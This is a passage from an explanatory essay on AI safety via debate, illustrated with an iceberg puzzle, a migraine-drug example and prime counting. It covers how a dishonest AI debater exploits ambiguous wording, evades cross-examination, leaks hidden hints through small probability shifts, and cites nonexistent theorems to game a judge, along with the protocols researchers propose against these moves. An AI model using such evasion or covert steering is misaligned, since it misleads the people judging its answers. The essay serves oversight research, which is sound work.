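| Ice | 800 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 100 litres | 0 litres |
| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases by 100 litres (X1). This doesn't make the tub overflow, because the ice only fills space that the air used to occupy. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air inside it, an increase in displacement (X2) would raise the water level, but X2 is false because the total stays at 900 litres.

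The word "displacement" is ambiguous here too. At the start, 800 litres of ice are under the waterline, but the ice's weight pushes aside 900 litres of water. Someone could also count the air the iceberg displaces above the waterline.

The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues give a sample explanation, pointing out that the other side needed the total displacement to increase but is now defending only an increase for the ice. It uses about 220 of the 250 available characters, and the judge has to remember two rounds to follow it. They say such explanations might sometimes work but don't seem reliable. They also expect the problem to get much worse with less familiar ideas, since volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to grasp.

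A debater can make the same move with the medicine answer. "The drug is well tolerated" could mean that fewer than 2% of patients had severe side effects, which is true in the trial but doesn't imply that fewer than 5% stopped taking the drug. It could also mean that fewer than 5% stopped, which makes the implication trivial but the claim false. A patient who judges the debate and sees only the round about severe side effects will find that 6 of the 500 trial patients had them, and will rule for the wrong side.

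### Why shorter claims can be vaguer

This kind of switching is possible in any argument, but narrowing makes it harder to spot because the judge sees each claim with little of its context. Barnes told Filan that someone who sees "the iceberg" in one part of the argument can easily settle on a reading without realising that it conflicts with the one needed in a part they haven't seen.

Ought (2020), a research organisation then studying how to split up reasoning tasks, encountered this with a different set-up. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, then backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the researchers counted a claim as accepted only if every step passed.

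One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". He meant that they were immature adults, and he mentioned that one of them had finished college, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that made this clear. The limit was 200 characters, and the evidence was scattered over a review that might be 5,000 characters long.

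Under one way of combining the judges' ratings, the judges accepted nine false claims. Ambiguous or figurative wording contributed to three of these errors, and missing evidence contributed to eight. In one case, a reviewer was pleased that a film banned in China was reaching audiences, and the claim was that he was pleased specifically about its *political statement*. Nothing in the argument supported the part about the political statement. The judges didn't notice, and the second expert couldn't tell them because experts in that role could only quote the review.

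These results are fragile because the study used only 49 arguments, and accuracy was 67%, 59% or 55% depending on how the ratings were combined. No live opponent was choosing which step to attack, so the study is better evidence about judging claims out of context than about debate. It does suggest that an opponent needs to be able to say in its own words what is missing, as the OpenAI rules allowed.

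Barnes and colleagues also give a more abstract argument that ambiguity can make narrowing fail completely. For example, two debaters might dispute the result of a very long calculation. The dishonest debater states the starting point, the halfway point and a false result. If the halfway point is stated precisely, at least one of the two halves must contain an error, and the honest debater can contest that half. About 20 rounds of this reduce a million steps to a single step, which the judge checks.

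If a full description of the halfway point is too long for the judge to read, the debater has to summarise it, and the summary fits many different states. In the first round, the honest debater can resolve this with one good question. Only one halfway state follows from the starting point and only one leads to the false result, so the question can be about a detail on which those two states differ. A round or two later, the start and end of the disputed stretch are also summaries. A huge number of readings of the midpoint may then fit some reading of the start, and a huge number may fit some reading of the end, even though none fits both. In that case, no manageable number of questions will show which half contains the error.

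The judge can't rule against everyone who speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters do it too. Such a rule would also reward a debater for finding second meanings in its opponent's statements, which is easy to do with almost any sentence. The judge needs evidence that a debater changed its meaning to suit the objection, and the final claim alone can't provide that.

When there are only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one the other side meant before deciding what to contest. With more complicated concepts, the debate may not have room to settle every meaning in advance, and a debater asked later already knows which reading helps its case. The team therefore added cross-examination, which puts the question to a copy of the debater that has not seen how the argument developed.

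## Questioning copies of a debater that cannot confer

A debater that switches between two meanings has to know which one will help. Cross-examination prevents the switch by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater from before the objection was raised, so the copy cannot tell which answer would help.

### How the questioning works

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues had reached by the end of 2019, a debater can question the other side instead of making an argument:

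1. The questioner picks something the other debater wrote earlier, which can be a claim, an objection or a previous answer.
2. It writes a question about that text in at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of the other debater, exactly as it was just after writing the text, answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner can put the same question to a moderate number of fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show.
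5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript, where the judge reads them.

The copies can't see one another's answers or anything that happened later in the debate. The judge reads only what a debater quotes, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

Copying a language model is easy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can run the same model several times, or omit the later messages from its input.

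Suppose a debater argues that the migraine drug is well tolerated, and that fewer than 5% of patients therefore stopped taking it because of side effects. The opponent asks five copies of the debater whether "well tolerated" means that few patients had severe side effects or that few stopped taking the drug because of side effects. If they all choose severe side effects, the opponent accepts the claim and attacks the conclusion. If they all choose stopping, the opponent attacks the claim itself, since 31 of the 500 patients in the invented trial stopped. If the copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge two incompatible answers from the same debater.

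So the opponent can attack the reading that a debater's answers settle on or, if the answers are inconsistent, quote the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the iceberg puzzle by asking whether its "displacement" includes the air. An honest debater doesn't face this dilemma, at least in principle, because every step of its argument works under one reading.

### Counting primes up to 20

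Barnes and colleagues also give an example that anyone can check. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The honest debater objects, and the dispute narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. To defend this claim, the dishonest debater counts three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10".

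Everything now depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5:

| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in this range? | Can the two counts be added? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 is in both |
| 5 is left out | No, only 7 | Yes |

Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater could include 5 when defending the second count and leave it out when defending the addition. The honest debater therefore asks a copy to define the phrase using only the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The last round is then about whether two of the numbers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are prime, and the judge can check all five. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead.

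Asking for signs also kept the copy from answering with another vague phrase. If the honest debater had only asked what "between" meant, the copy could have answered "in the range from 5 to 10", which is just as ambiguous.

### How many copies to ask

How likely is an undecided debater to contradict itself? Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each copy independently gives one of them with probability q. All n copies give that answer with probability qⁿ, and all give the other with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least two copies disagree is therefore

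1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance that a copy gives the usual answer (q) | 5 copies disagree | 10 copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 40% |

Asking several copies the same question easily exposes a debater whose claim has no settled meaning. If the debater gives the same answer 95% of the time, five copies will usually agree, and it would take 45 to have a 90% chance of catching an inconsistency. But that debater has more or less committed itself to one reading of its claim, which the opponent can attack.

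The formula assumes that the copies answer independently. If developers run a language model with no randomness, every copy gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating the question achieves nothing. The opponent would have to ask different questions whose answers should be consistent with each other.

Honest debaters also face a problem. If a debater misreads a question once in twenty tries, ten copies have a 40% chance of producing at least one misreading, and the 2019 rules let the questioner show that answer and leave out the other nine. A judge who sees an odd answer should at least know how many copies gave the usual one.

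### Evasion and trick questions

A debater can try to avoid the dilemma by never giving a definite answer. Its copies might all reply that tolerability is complex when asked whether "well tolerated" refers to severe side effects or to stopping treatment, and say that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to meet any reasonable complaint, then quoting the reply as evidence of evasion if the debater still won't answer. They also argue that a debater has to make specific claims to make its case. If its copies won't say whether a statement is true, it shouldn't be able to rely on that statement later.

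This seems right for a debater that needs "well tolerated" to support a conclusion. It is less helpful when the vague sentence *is* the conclusion, because the debater may not need the sentence for anything else. The judge then has to decide whether refusing to explain the sentence is a reason to reject it, which is a question about the burden of proof. Barnes and colleagues themselves think some dishonest strategy may well defeat cross-examination, probably by mixing evasion with inconsistency.

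An opponent can also misuse the copies by asking a trick question, such as whether "stopped taking it" includes a patient who quit on the trial's final day, after taking the last pill. Honest copies might disagree only because they had never considered the question, and the opponent could present the disagreement as proof of lying. This is a danger under the 2019 rules, which tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to rule against anyone caught misleading them. But this patient can't affect the result when 31 patients stopped and the claim allows at most 24. A judge should count a contradiction only if the verdict on the disputed claim depends on which answer is right, and the honest debater may have to explain why it doesn't.

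Training could be difficult too. Cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game may have no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one would gain by switching. In that case, the debaters could keep changing tactics during training without settling on honest answers. Barnes and colleagues also worry that if judges reward only complete honesty, a debater that sometimes misleads would gain nothing by misleading less often.

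### What separate copies add in theory

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination lets perfect debaters help a judge settle a larger class of problems, called NEXP. Without it, they can only help with problems in a class called PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. One example from Irving and colleagues is counting an extremely large collection whose items are each easy to check. The computer can go through the items one at a time and remember only the running total.

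For some problems in NEXP, the proof of a "yes" answer may be astronomically long. For example, a short rule can describe a network with more points than anyone could list, and the problem is to decide whether you can colour every point red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. A complete colouring would prove that you can, but it would be too long for any judge to read.

If Alice falsely says that such a colouring exists, she can invent colours as the debate proceeds, often choosing each one to avoid a clash with those she has already given. Separate copies of Alice can't do this, because each is asked about one point without knowing what the others said. If the copies always agree on the colour of each point, their answers define one complete colouring. No valid colouring exists, so two linked points must have the same colour. Bob asks one copy about each of them, and the judge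 sees that the colours match. If the copies disagree about a point, Bob asks several of them about it and shows the judge two different colours.

The same method helps with calculations whose halfway state is too long to write out. Copies of the debater from the start of the debate can answer questions about any detail of any stage. The opponent can therefore treat the debater as if it had written down the whole calculation, and trace the mistake to a single step. If the debater then changes a detail to hide the mistake, a copy from the start will probably contradict the debater.

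Bob needs to know which two points to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows what the other would answer, because both are copies of the same system. This may not be true even of copies, since each could spend all its effort on its own side of the case. Developers might be able to give both debaters access to the same internal workings, but two models from different companies would not have this access. The assumption matters when there are far too many possible questions to try, but it hardly matters for the medicine answer, where the opponent can ask about each plausible meaning in turn.

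The theory also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a program that never misreads a quotation. Irving and colleagues call results of this kind analogies and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. No one has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, although most researchers expect it is.

### Putting a probability on each step

Assuming unlimited computing power can hide the possibility that an honest debater must search through every possible answer to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only somewhat more computation than solving the problem alone would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

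In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, one debater writes out all its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for a similar procedure, in which one debater carries out the judge's own checking and the other accepts it or points to an error. The amount the judge must read then grows very slowly with the number of elementary operations in the checking. For about a million operations, it works out to about 23 bits. This kind of cross-examination finds a wrong step, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what a phrase means.

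Pointing to a wrong step works well if the step is definitely right or wrong. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a "clear methodological flaw". People will disagree about which flaws are clear, so for each study, the debater must state the probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. The opponent can accept or challenge this number. If the opponent challenges a 75% estimate, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

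If the opponent accepts, the protocol draws an outcome with the stated probability, and the review continues. A study rated 75% likely to be flawed is therefore treated as flawed three times in four. To prevent either side from rigging the draw, each debater gets a random number from a copy of the other, and the two numbers together decide the outcome.

Restating a vague judgement as a prediction about raters is a clever way to make it refutable. "This study has a clear flaw" has no threshold, but "about 75% of raters will say it has a clear flaw" can turn out to be false. The prediction doesn't settle what a clear flaw is, though. Half the raters might be thinking of small samples and the other half of missing control groups. If most raters share a misconception, the debater has to predict their mistaken answer to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how far their results extend to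 human judgements that are sometimes wrong.

Under their theorem, an honestly defended true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time (completeness), and a false claim wins at most 2/5 of the time, whatever its defender does (soundness). Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors less likely. With 101 independent debates, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

The result also requires that small errors in individual judgements can't change the final answer much. An average of many people's replies meets this condition, but a rule that depends on whether an odd or even number of them said yes does not, because one mistaken reply reverses the answer. When the condition holds, the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. If an error in the judgements can shift the final probability by no more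 than its own size, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements to resolve one challenge, so nobody could run it as written.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human raters to be used in training. When someone later uses the system, the protocol still runs, but the user gets the first debater's output as long as the second doesn't object. A patient would have to trust that training had made the second debater good at objecting.

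### Winning honestly while hinting at something else

The judge in this protocol can check a stated probability only to within a margin of error. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that a debater can use this margin to communicate something nobody asked about. Their informal example is a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can win with accurate evidence selected to point toward that cause.

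In the mathematical version, the debater starts with an honest estimate for each step, then moves every estimate up slightly if the hidden statement is true and down slightly if it is false. Holland and colleagues show that a small enough shift hardly affects who wins, keeping the debater's chance of winning within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the underlying procedure would answer yes. The information the transcript reveals about the hidden statement grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reaches a fixed share of what there is to know. A large shift is riskier because the opponent is likely to challenge it.

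With the same setting that led to 20 million judgements, the theorem covers shifts of up to 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, the formula levels off only after nearly six million steps, up to an unspecified constant factor, so the proven leak is very slow. A debater writing ordinary sentences can choose its facts, their order and its wording, so it probably has much more freedom than this, but the theorem doesn't measure that freedom.

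As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues also propose letting the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. A steady shift in one direction shows up in this average because honest errors tend to cancel out. With this check, a debater whose shift is large enough to detect wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. Detecting a shift of 1/2400 takes a run of 256 steps, and detecting a shift half that size takes 1,024. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of passing on information.

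The theorems are about what a transcript contains, and they don't show that a human reader would notice the hint or believe it. They do identify a limit of cross-examination, which can make a debater say what "well tolerated" means but can't make the debater mention the side effect that this patient would care about most.

### Language models under questioning

There is little direct evidence that separate copies help. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but they give no success rate. Experiments with language models have tested parts of the idea.

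The best-known example is *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), in which one model made a factual claim and a second, the examiner, asked it an average of six or seven questions before deciding whether the claim was correct. In one case, a model claimed that Hera was the Greek god of marriage, but named Hymenaeus when the examiner asked who the god of marriage was.

When ChatGPT was both examiner and examinee, and the majority of three examinations decided the verdict, the examiner caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, depending on the set of questions. Asking the model whether it was sure caught 18% to 36%. Of the claims the examiner rejected, 82% to 87% were false. These results suggest that contradictions are a useful sign that a model is unreliable on the subject.

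Questioning copies is much less useful when the model is consistently wrong. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had given at least one false answer under questioning, compared with about half of those where the examiner caught the false claim. (The 80% figure is rough because it comes from fewer than 48 cases.) One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, then repeated this under questioning and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges at each. The model had described a cube, so its two answers were consistent with each other.

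A debater that is consistent but wrong is supposed to lose because the opponent can attack its commitments, but that requires an opponent who can recognize the error. An examiner that also thinks an octahedron has eight corners will find nothing to attack. The same could happen in a debate between two copies of one model, since they probably share most of their mistakes.

*LM vs LM* differs from the 2019 proposal in several ways. The model under questioning could see the earlier rounds, which made it easier to stay consistent. It was not rewarded for deception, and its claims were mostly definite statements of fact. The study therefore shows that questioning can reveal ignorance, but not that it can stop a determined debater from exploiting a vague phrase.

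An examiner also needs good questions. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a program that breaks a model's explanation into short statements, looks for connections between them, and turns those connections into yes-or-no questions. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the model has to identify who is giving. Its explanation states that the Jewish guest is giving items, but its answer is the Sikh guest. The program then generates the question "Is donating items giving?", and only a "no" would be consistent with the model's answer.

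People rated each question by whether it could expose a contradiction and whether the program had correctly worked out what a consistent model would reply. The best version of the program got the top score for 45.0% of its questions (18 of 40), compared with 38.3% (23 of 60) for the best method that used only a language model. Villa and colleagues used only 20 starting questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The program failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time, though software can detect and discard those failures. The experiment didn't test whether the questions helped a judge reach the right verdict.

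An alternative is to let the judge ask the questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports preliminary runs in which the judge, a language model, could question the debaters between rounds. This had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy, and the experimenters dropped the option. They describe the result as consistent with what Khan and colleagues found in 2024.

This result shouldn't count heavily against cross-examination by an opponent, who knows the subject better than the judge and can question copies of the debater from before the objection was raised. But it is a reason not to expect much from a protocol that leaves the questioning to a lay reader. None of these studies gave a debater separate copies of its opponent to question and then measured whether judges became more accurate.

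### When nobody can make a copy

Barnes and colleagues were running debates between people, so they had to find substitutes for copying. One was to replay part of the debate. If a debater's explanation of an earlier phrase surprises the opponent, the two return to the round where the phrase appeared, the debater commits to a meaning, and they continue from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

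Their other idea was to use teams of two. When a debater gives a suspicious answer, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed phrase answers the same question. The opponent's teammate then tries to guess which answer came from the person who hadn't seen the rest. A correct guess wins the debate, on the theory that an honest pair would give answers that are hard to tell apart. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this. Its obvious weakness is that a random guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to lose has good reason to challenge an honest answer.

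A patient at home can't copy or rewind a model as precisely as a researcher can, but she may be able to approximate this by opening several new conversations. In each, she could paste in her original question and the model's answer, then ask whether "well tolerated" means that few patients had severe side effects or that few stopped taking the drug. She should leave out her own doubts, since these might suggest which answer she wants. The conversations may still not be true copies, because the product may remember her earlier ones or the company may have changed the model since. If the answers differ, the phrase didn't have one settled meaning. If they agree, she has a more precise claim, which she still needs to check against the trial report.

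## Who must prove what, and who loses by default

Suppose a debater says that the migraine drug is "generally well tolerated". When its opponent asks what that means, it answers that tolerability is complex, and neither debater produces the trial report. The patient has learned almost nothing about the drug but still has to pick a winner, so the result depends on which debater has the burden of proof. Debate researchers have used several rules for assigning that burden, and some of them make a vague answer the safest one.

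### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example that the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore used to explain the burden of proof. A man wants an investor to put money into his property, and a rival opposes it. The investor will pay only if he becomes convinced that the property is profitable. The owner therefore has the burden of persuasion, which means that he loses if the investor is still in doubt at the end, even if the rival has said nothing. But the rival takes a risk by staying silent, because he can't tell how little it might take to convince the investor.

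The burden of production applies earlier. A side that must bring evidence on a point but brings none loses the point before anyone weighs the evidence. In a trial, the burden of persuasion stays with one party, while the burden of production can pass back and forth. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Legal standards range from a "scintilla" (any evidence at all) to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

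The verifier must also decide what to conclude when a side fails to meet its burden of proof. If a debater can't show that fewer than 5% of patients stopped taking the drug, a patient judging the debate could treat the claim as unproved, or as false, which would mean that at least 5% stopped. These are easy to confuse when the debate must have a winner, because a losing answer looks like a disproved one.

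### Who has to answer a critical question

The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studied arguments as moves in a dialogue, matched common patterns of argument with "critical questions", which are standard ways of challenging them. In an appeal to expert opinion, for example, someone argues that a drug is probably well tolerated because a specialist says so. A listener can ask whether the specialist is an expert in the right field, whether her statement implies the conclusion, whether she is reliable, whether other specialists agree, and whether she has evidence.

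Theorists disagreed about what happens when someone asks one of these questions. According to one theory, the argument fails until the speaker answers. According to another, the question has no force until the person asking it provides some evidence for the doubt. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, made this depend on the question. Their computer model, named after a Greek sceptic, divides what an argument relies on into three kinds:

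- An ordinary premise needs support from the start, unless the other side accepts it. An example is that the specialist actually said the drug is well tolerated.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the speaker has to support it. An example is that she based her opinion on evidence.
- An exception defeats the argument if the critic can support it. An example is that she is unreliable.

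Gordon and colleagues put the burden of production on whichever side has better access to the evidence. A critic can show that a specialist is unreliable by finding a few bad mistakes, but a defender would struggle to prove that she has never made any.

The same reasoning suggests treating the claim that a phrase has a definite meaning as an assumption. People can accept a vague phrase in ordinary conversation, but once someone questions it, the speaker is usually best placed to say what it meant.

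### The same arguments under different standards

In Carneades, an argument counts only if everything it relies on holds. A claim meets the "scintilla of evidence" standard if at least one argument for it counts. Under "best argument", an argument that counts for the claim must outrank every one that counts against it. Under "dialectical validity", at least one argument must count for the claim and none against it.

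Gordon and colleagues illustrate the effect of these choices with a killing. The defendant claims self-defence, and a witness testifies that the victim attacked him with a knife. Another witness testifies that he had time to run away. If the court finds the two testimonies equally strong, self-defence succeeds in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to persuade the jury that it was not self-defence. It fails in a civil case, where the defendant has to establish it. (The model simplifies the law, and its inventors don't claim that their standards match real legal ones.)

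The same thing can happen with the migraine drug. Suppose the patient can't get the trial report, and the claim is that fewer than 5% of patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects. One system quotes a specialist who says so. The other quotes a patients' newsletter that puts the figure at 6%. The specialist and the newsletter's writer both say they have read the report, and nobody challenges either of them.

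| Standard | The patient trusts the specialist more | The patient can't rank the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | The claim stands | The claim stands |
| Best argument | The claim stands | The claim fails |
| Dialectical validity | The claim fails | The claim fails |

In the invented trial, 31 of 500 patients (6.2%) stopped, so the claim is false. Only dialectical validity rejects the claim regardless of which source the patient prefers. But that standard would also reject a true claim whenever the critic found one dissenting source that nobody could discredit.

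Unless somebody has to say what a claim means, a stricter standard doesn't help protect the patient from vague claims, and it can leave the patient more exposed to them. If the claim is that the drug is "well tolerated", the specialist's statement still supports it. The newsletter's 6% counts against it only if a drug that 6% of patients stop taking is not well tolerated. The speaker can question that premise, and the critic has no agreed threshold to support it with. The argument against the claim then no longer counts, so the vague claim passes dialectical validity while the precise one fails.

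### Do legal burdens belong in ordinary argument?

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports that in 2007 the psychologists Hahn and Oaksford objected to the "hasty transference" of legal burdens to everyday argument. A court has to decide each case, so it needs a threshold of proof and a rule for what happens when the evidence falls short of it. Someone reading about a drug can just become slightly more or less confident. Burdens of proof can also encourage people to argue "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong", which the legal writer Gaskins thought was a spreading style of public argument. A speaker who calls a drug "well tolerated" and won't explain what that means can always argue this way.

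*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* argues that legal and everyday argument share a structure. In Wigmore's example, an investor's doubt determines who wins even though he is not in court. The paper also cites the legal scholar Allen, who defended courts on the grounds that they have to decide without full knowledge and that everyone involved knows the standards in advance.

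*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that in most reasoned discussion, everyone must give reasons for the claims they make, and a burden of proof on only one side is the exception. On this view, law and formal debate are different because they don't aim at the truth.

AI debate doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it must end in a verdict, as a trial does, but researchers want that verdict to be true. A sensible compromise is to have a default rule that decides the winner when the arguments don't, while still requiring each side to support what it asserts. If the critic says that 31 patients stopped, it should give the patient a source for that number, just as the speaker should give her one for "fewer than 5%".

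The objection is stronger for a patient at home, who doesn't have to declare a winner. She can decide that the drug is probably tolerable and ask her doctor about the rest. But a vague claim is a problem for her too, because unless she knows what it means, she can't tell how much a trial result should change her confidence in it.

### How a vague speaker would use each default

The OpenAI team's 2019 debate rules let an argument stand if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. A speaker can exploit this with a vague claim such as "well tolerated", because any number the critic produces is compatible with some reading of the phrase. A speaker can also exploit it with a precise argument whose mistake is hard enough to find. Dutch civil courts have a similar rule with a safeguard, according to Gordon and colleagues. The courts must accept factual claims that the other party doesn't question, but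 someone claiming that a contract exists must first produce evidence of the offer and acceptance. A debate could similarly count silence as agreement only after the speaker has named a finding that would refute its claim.

Under the 2019 rules, the judge must also treat a point as true if both debaters accept it, including an objection that one of them concedes. A vague speaker who calls the drug "generally well tolerated" would freely concede that some patients stop taking it, because the claim allows for that, and the concession could make the speaker seem fair-minded. A speaker who had claimed "fewer than 5%" could not concede that 31 of the 500 patients stopped without abandoning that claim. Agreement can also mislead the judge when both debaters accept that the side effects are "manageable" but mean different things by it.

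The OpenAI team doubted that judges should take every concession as the truth, even when the claims aren't vague. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning. It gains by raising any objection with a better chance of success, say 15%. The honest debater would then have an 85% chance of winning if it contested the objection. If conceding would leave it with an 88% chance, it should concede, even though the objection is probably false. A judge who took that concession as the truth would believe something the honest debater didn't.

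The rule that a debater caught lying loses follows from the assumption that at least one side is perfectly honest. If one side clearly lies, the other must be the honest one, so a lay verifier doesn't have to weigh two long cases against each other. The OpenAI team acknowledged that the assumption can easily be false. They argued that judging as if it were true could still give debaters the right incentive, if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest opponent more than half the time. Honesty would then be the best strategy, however the judge ruled when both sides lied.

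A vague speaker has an advantage under this rule because it says nothing definite enough to be a lie, while its critic has to give numbers and can get one wrong. If the critic says that 35 patients stopped when the report says 31, the patient judging the debate catches the mistake and may rule for the speaker, although either number refutes "fewer than 5%". Cross-examination reduces this advantage because the speaker may contradict itself when questioned. If neither system has been trained to debate honestly, it would be safer to count an error only against the claim that depends on it.

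The strictest default comes from experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model solve mathematics problems, the same model criticise the solutions in a separate role, and a weaker model judge them. They told the judge to accept standard definitions and well-known undergraduate facts without proof, but to mark a solution incorrect if it cited an advanced result without proving it completely. The solver therefore has the burden of proof even if the critic never notices the citation. One reason for the rule was that the solver might cite theorems that don't exist.

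A vague speaker would write "by a standard argument" or "as is well known" instead of naming a theorem, hoping that the judge applies the exemption. Kenton and colleagues let the judge decide what counts as standard and what counts as advanced, so whether this works depends on how well the judge knows the subject. The nearest equivalent for a patient would be to reject "studies show that it is well tolerated" unless the system supplies a passage she can open and read. She might still accept "doctors know that it is well tolerated" as common knowledge, and she is badly placed to tell which medical facts really are.

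### Who has to define "generally"?

A debate could require the critic to show that "generally well tolerated" is false under every reasonable definition, or it could put some or all of that work on the speaker. These choices give different results with the same trial:

| Rule | When the answer stands | Result in the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| The critic must show that no reasonable definition works. | At least one reasonable definition makes it true. | It stands, because only 1.2% of patients had severe side effects. |
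| The speaker must choose a definition. | The chosen definition makes it true. | It stands if it means that fewer than 2% had severe side effects, and fails if it means that fewer than 5% stopped. |
| The speaker must defend every reasonable definition. | All reasonable definitions make it true. | It fails, because 6.2% stopped. |

If the critic bears the whole burden of proof, a vague answer is almost unbeatable. Suppose "well tolerated" has three reasonable senses, each with four reasonable thresholds. The critic must refute all twelve resulting claims, because the speaker wins if even one is left unrefuted. The critic may have only 250 characters to do this.

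Making the speaker defend every definition resembles the US Federal Trade Commission's rule for ads with more than one reasonable reading. But an advertiser has months to choose its words and can test them on customers. A debater has to write quickly and can't rule out every unintended reading, so honest debaters would lose too often.

Requiring the speaker to choose a reading seems best. The speaker only has to add one sentence, and the patient learns which question the speaker is answering. But the critic should have to justify its request first, or it could demand a definition of every word. It could name two reasonable readings and show that one makes the claim true and the other makes it false. Severe side effects and stopping treatment are two such readings here. This borrows from both theories of critical questions, because the critic needs a little evidence that the ambiguity matters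 and the speaker then has to resolve it.

If the speaker still won't choose a reading, the judge needs a default. By 2020, the OpenAI team had added a person whose only job was to answer debaters' questions about what the original problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and didn't see the debate, so they couldn't adjust the meaning to help one side. A patient can do the same job for her own question. If she says before the debate that she wants to know whether she will be able to stay on the drug, that becomes the default reading of "well tolerated", and refusing to choose no longer protects the answer. The trial then counts against the answer, and she doesn't have to claim that the speaker originally meant this.

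### Claims that a speaker won't commit to

The OpenAI team's rule penalises debaters for relying on a claim after refusing to commit to it. It does not penalise vagueness alone, because honest speakers are vague too. The opponent enforces the rule by quoting the evasive answer whenever the claim comes up again.

Suppose the speaker recommends the drug partly because patients rarely have to stop taking it. When asked whether fewer than 5% stopped, it won't answer and says the question is badly framed. The patient then ignores the part of the recommendation that depends on patients rarely stopping, and considers whatever else the speaker has offered. She doesn't have to decide whether the speaker was evading the question or objecting fairly.

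The rule is a small burden for most honest debaters. A debater that has used a loose phrase can say which meaning it intended and continue. If it doesn't know how many patients stopped, it can say so. It then can't rely on the number, but it had no grounds to rely on it before.

An honest debater whose evidence falls short of certainty may also commit to a probability, such as a 70% chance that fewer than 5% stopped. But a judge who picks whichever debater gave the higher probability to what actually happened will encourage exaggeration. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 98% and a rival claims 99.99%. The rival wins whenever the event happens, which is 98% of the time. The OpenAI team's 2020 rules therefore replaced winning and losing with a score for such claims. Under a logarithmic score, a debater loses more points the less probability it gave to what happened. In this example,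 the honest debater loses about 0.10 points on average and the exaggerator about 0.18.

The rule is less fair to people whose knowledge can't easily be put as definite claims. An experienced doctor may be right that patients "do fine" on a drug without being able to say what share of them would have to stop taking it before she changed her mind. Excluding her judgement would lose useful evidence. She might be able to make a related but more definite claim, such as that most of her patients renew the prescription, but this won't always be possible.

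The judge can apply the rule even when the vague sentence is the speaker's final answer, by treating that answer as something the speaker relies on to win. A speaker that won't commit to any reading of "generally well tolerated" would then have no answer to put against "about 6% of patients stopped". If both speakers refuse to commit, the patient should conclude that the debate hasn't answered her question, although "nobody has measured this" would count as a commitment.

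The OpenAI team offered the rule in an informal argument for cross-examination and didn't report a separate test of it. A speaker might defeat the rule by giving more reasons than its opponent has room to question.

### The price of a strict burden

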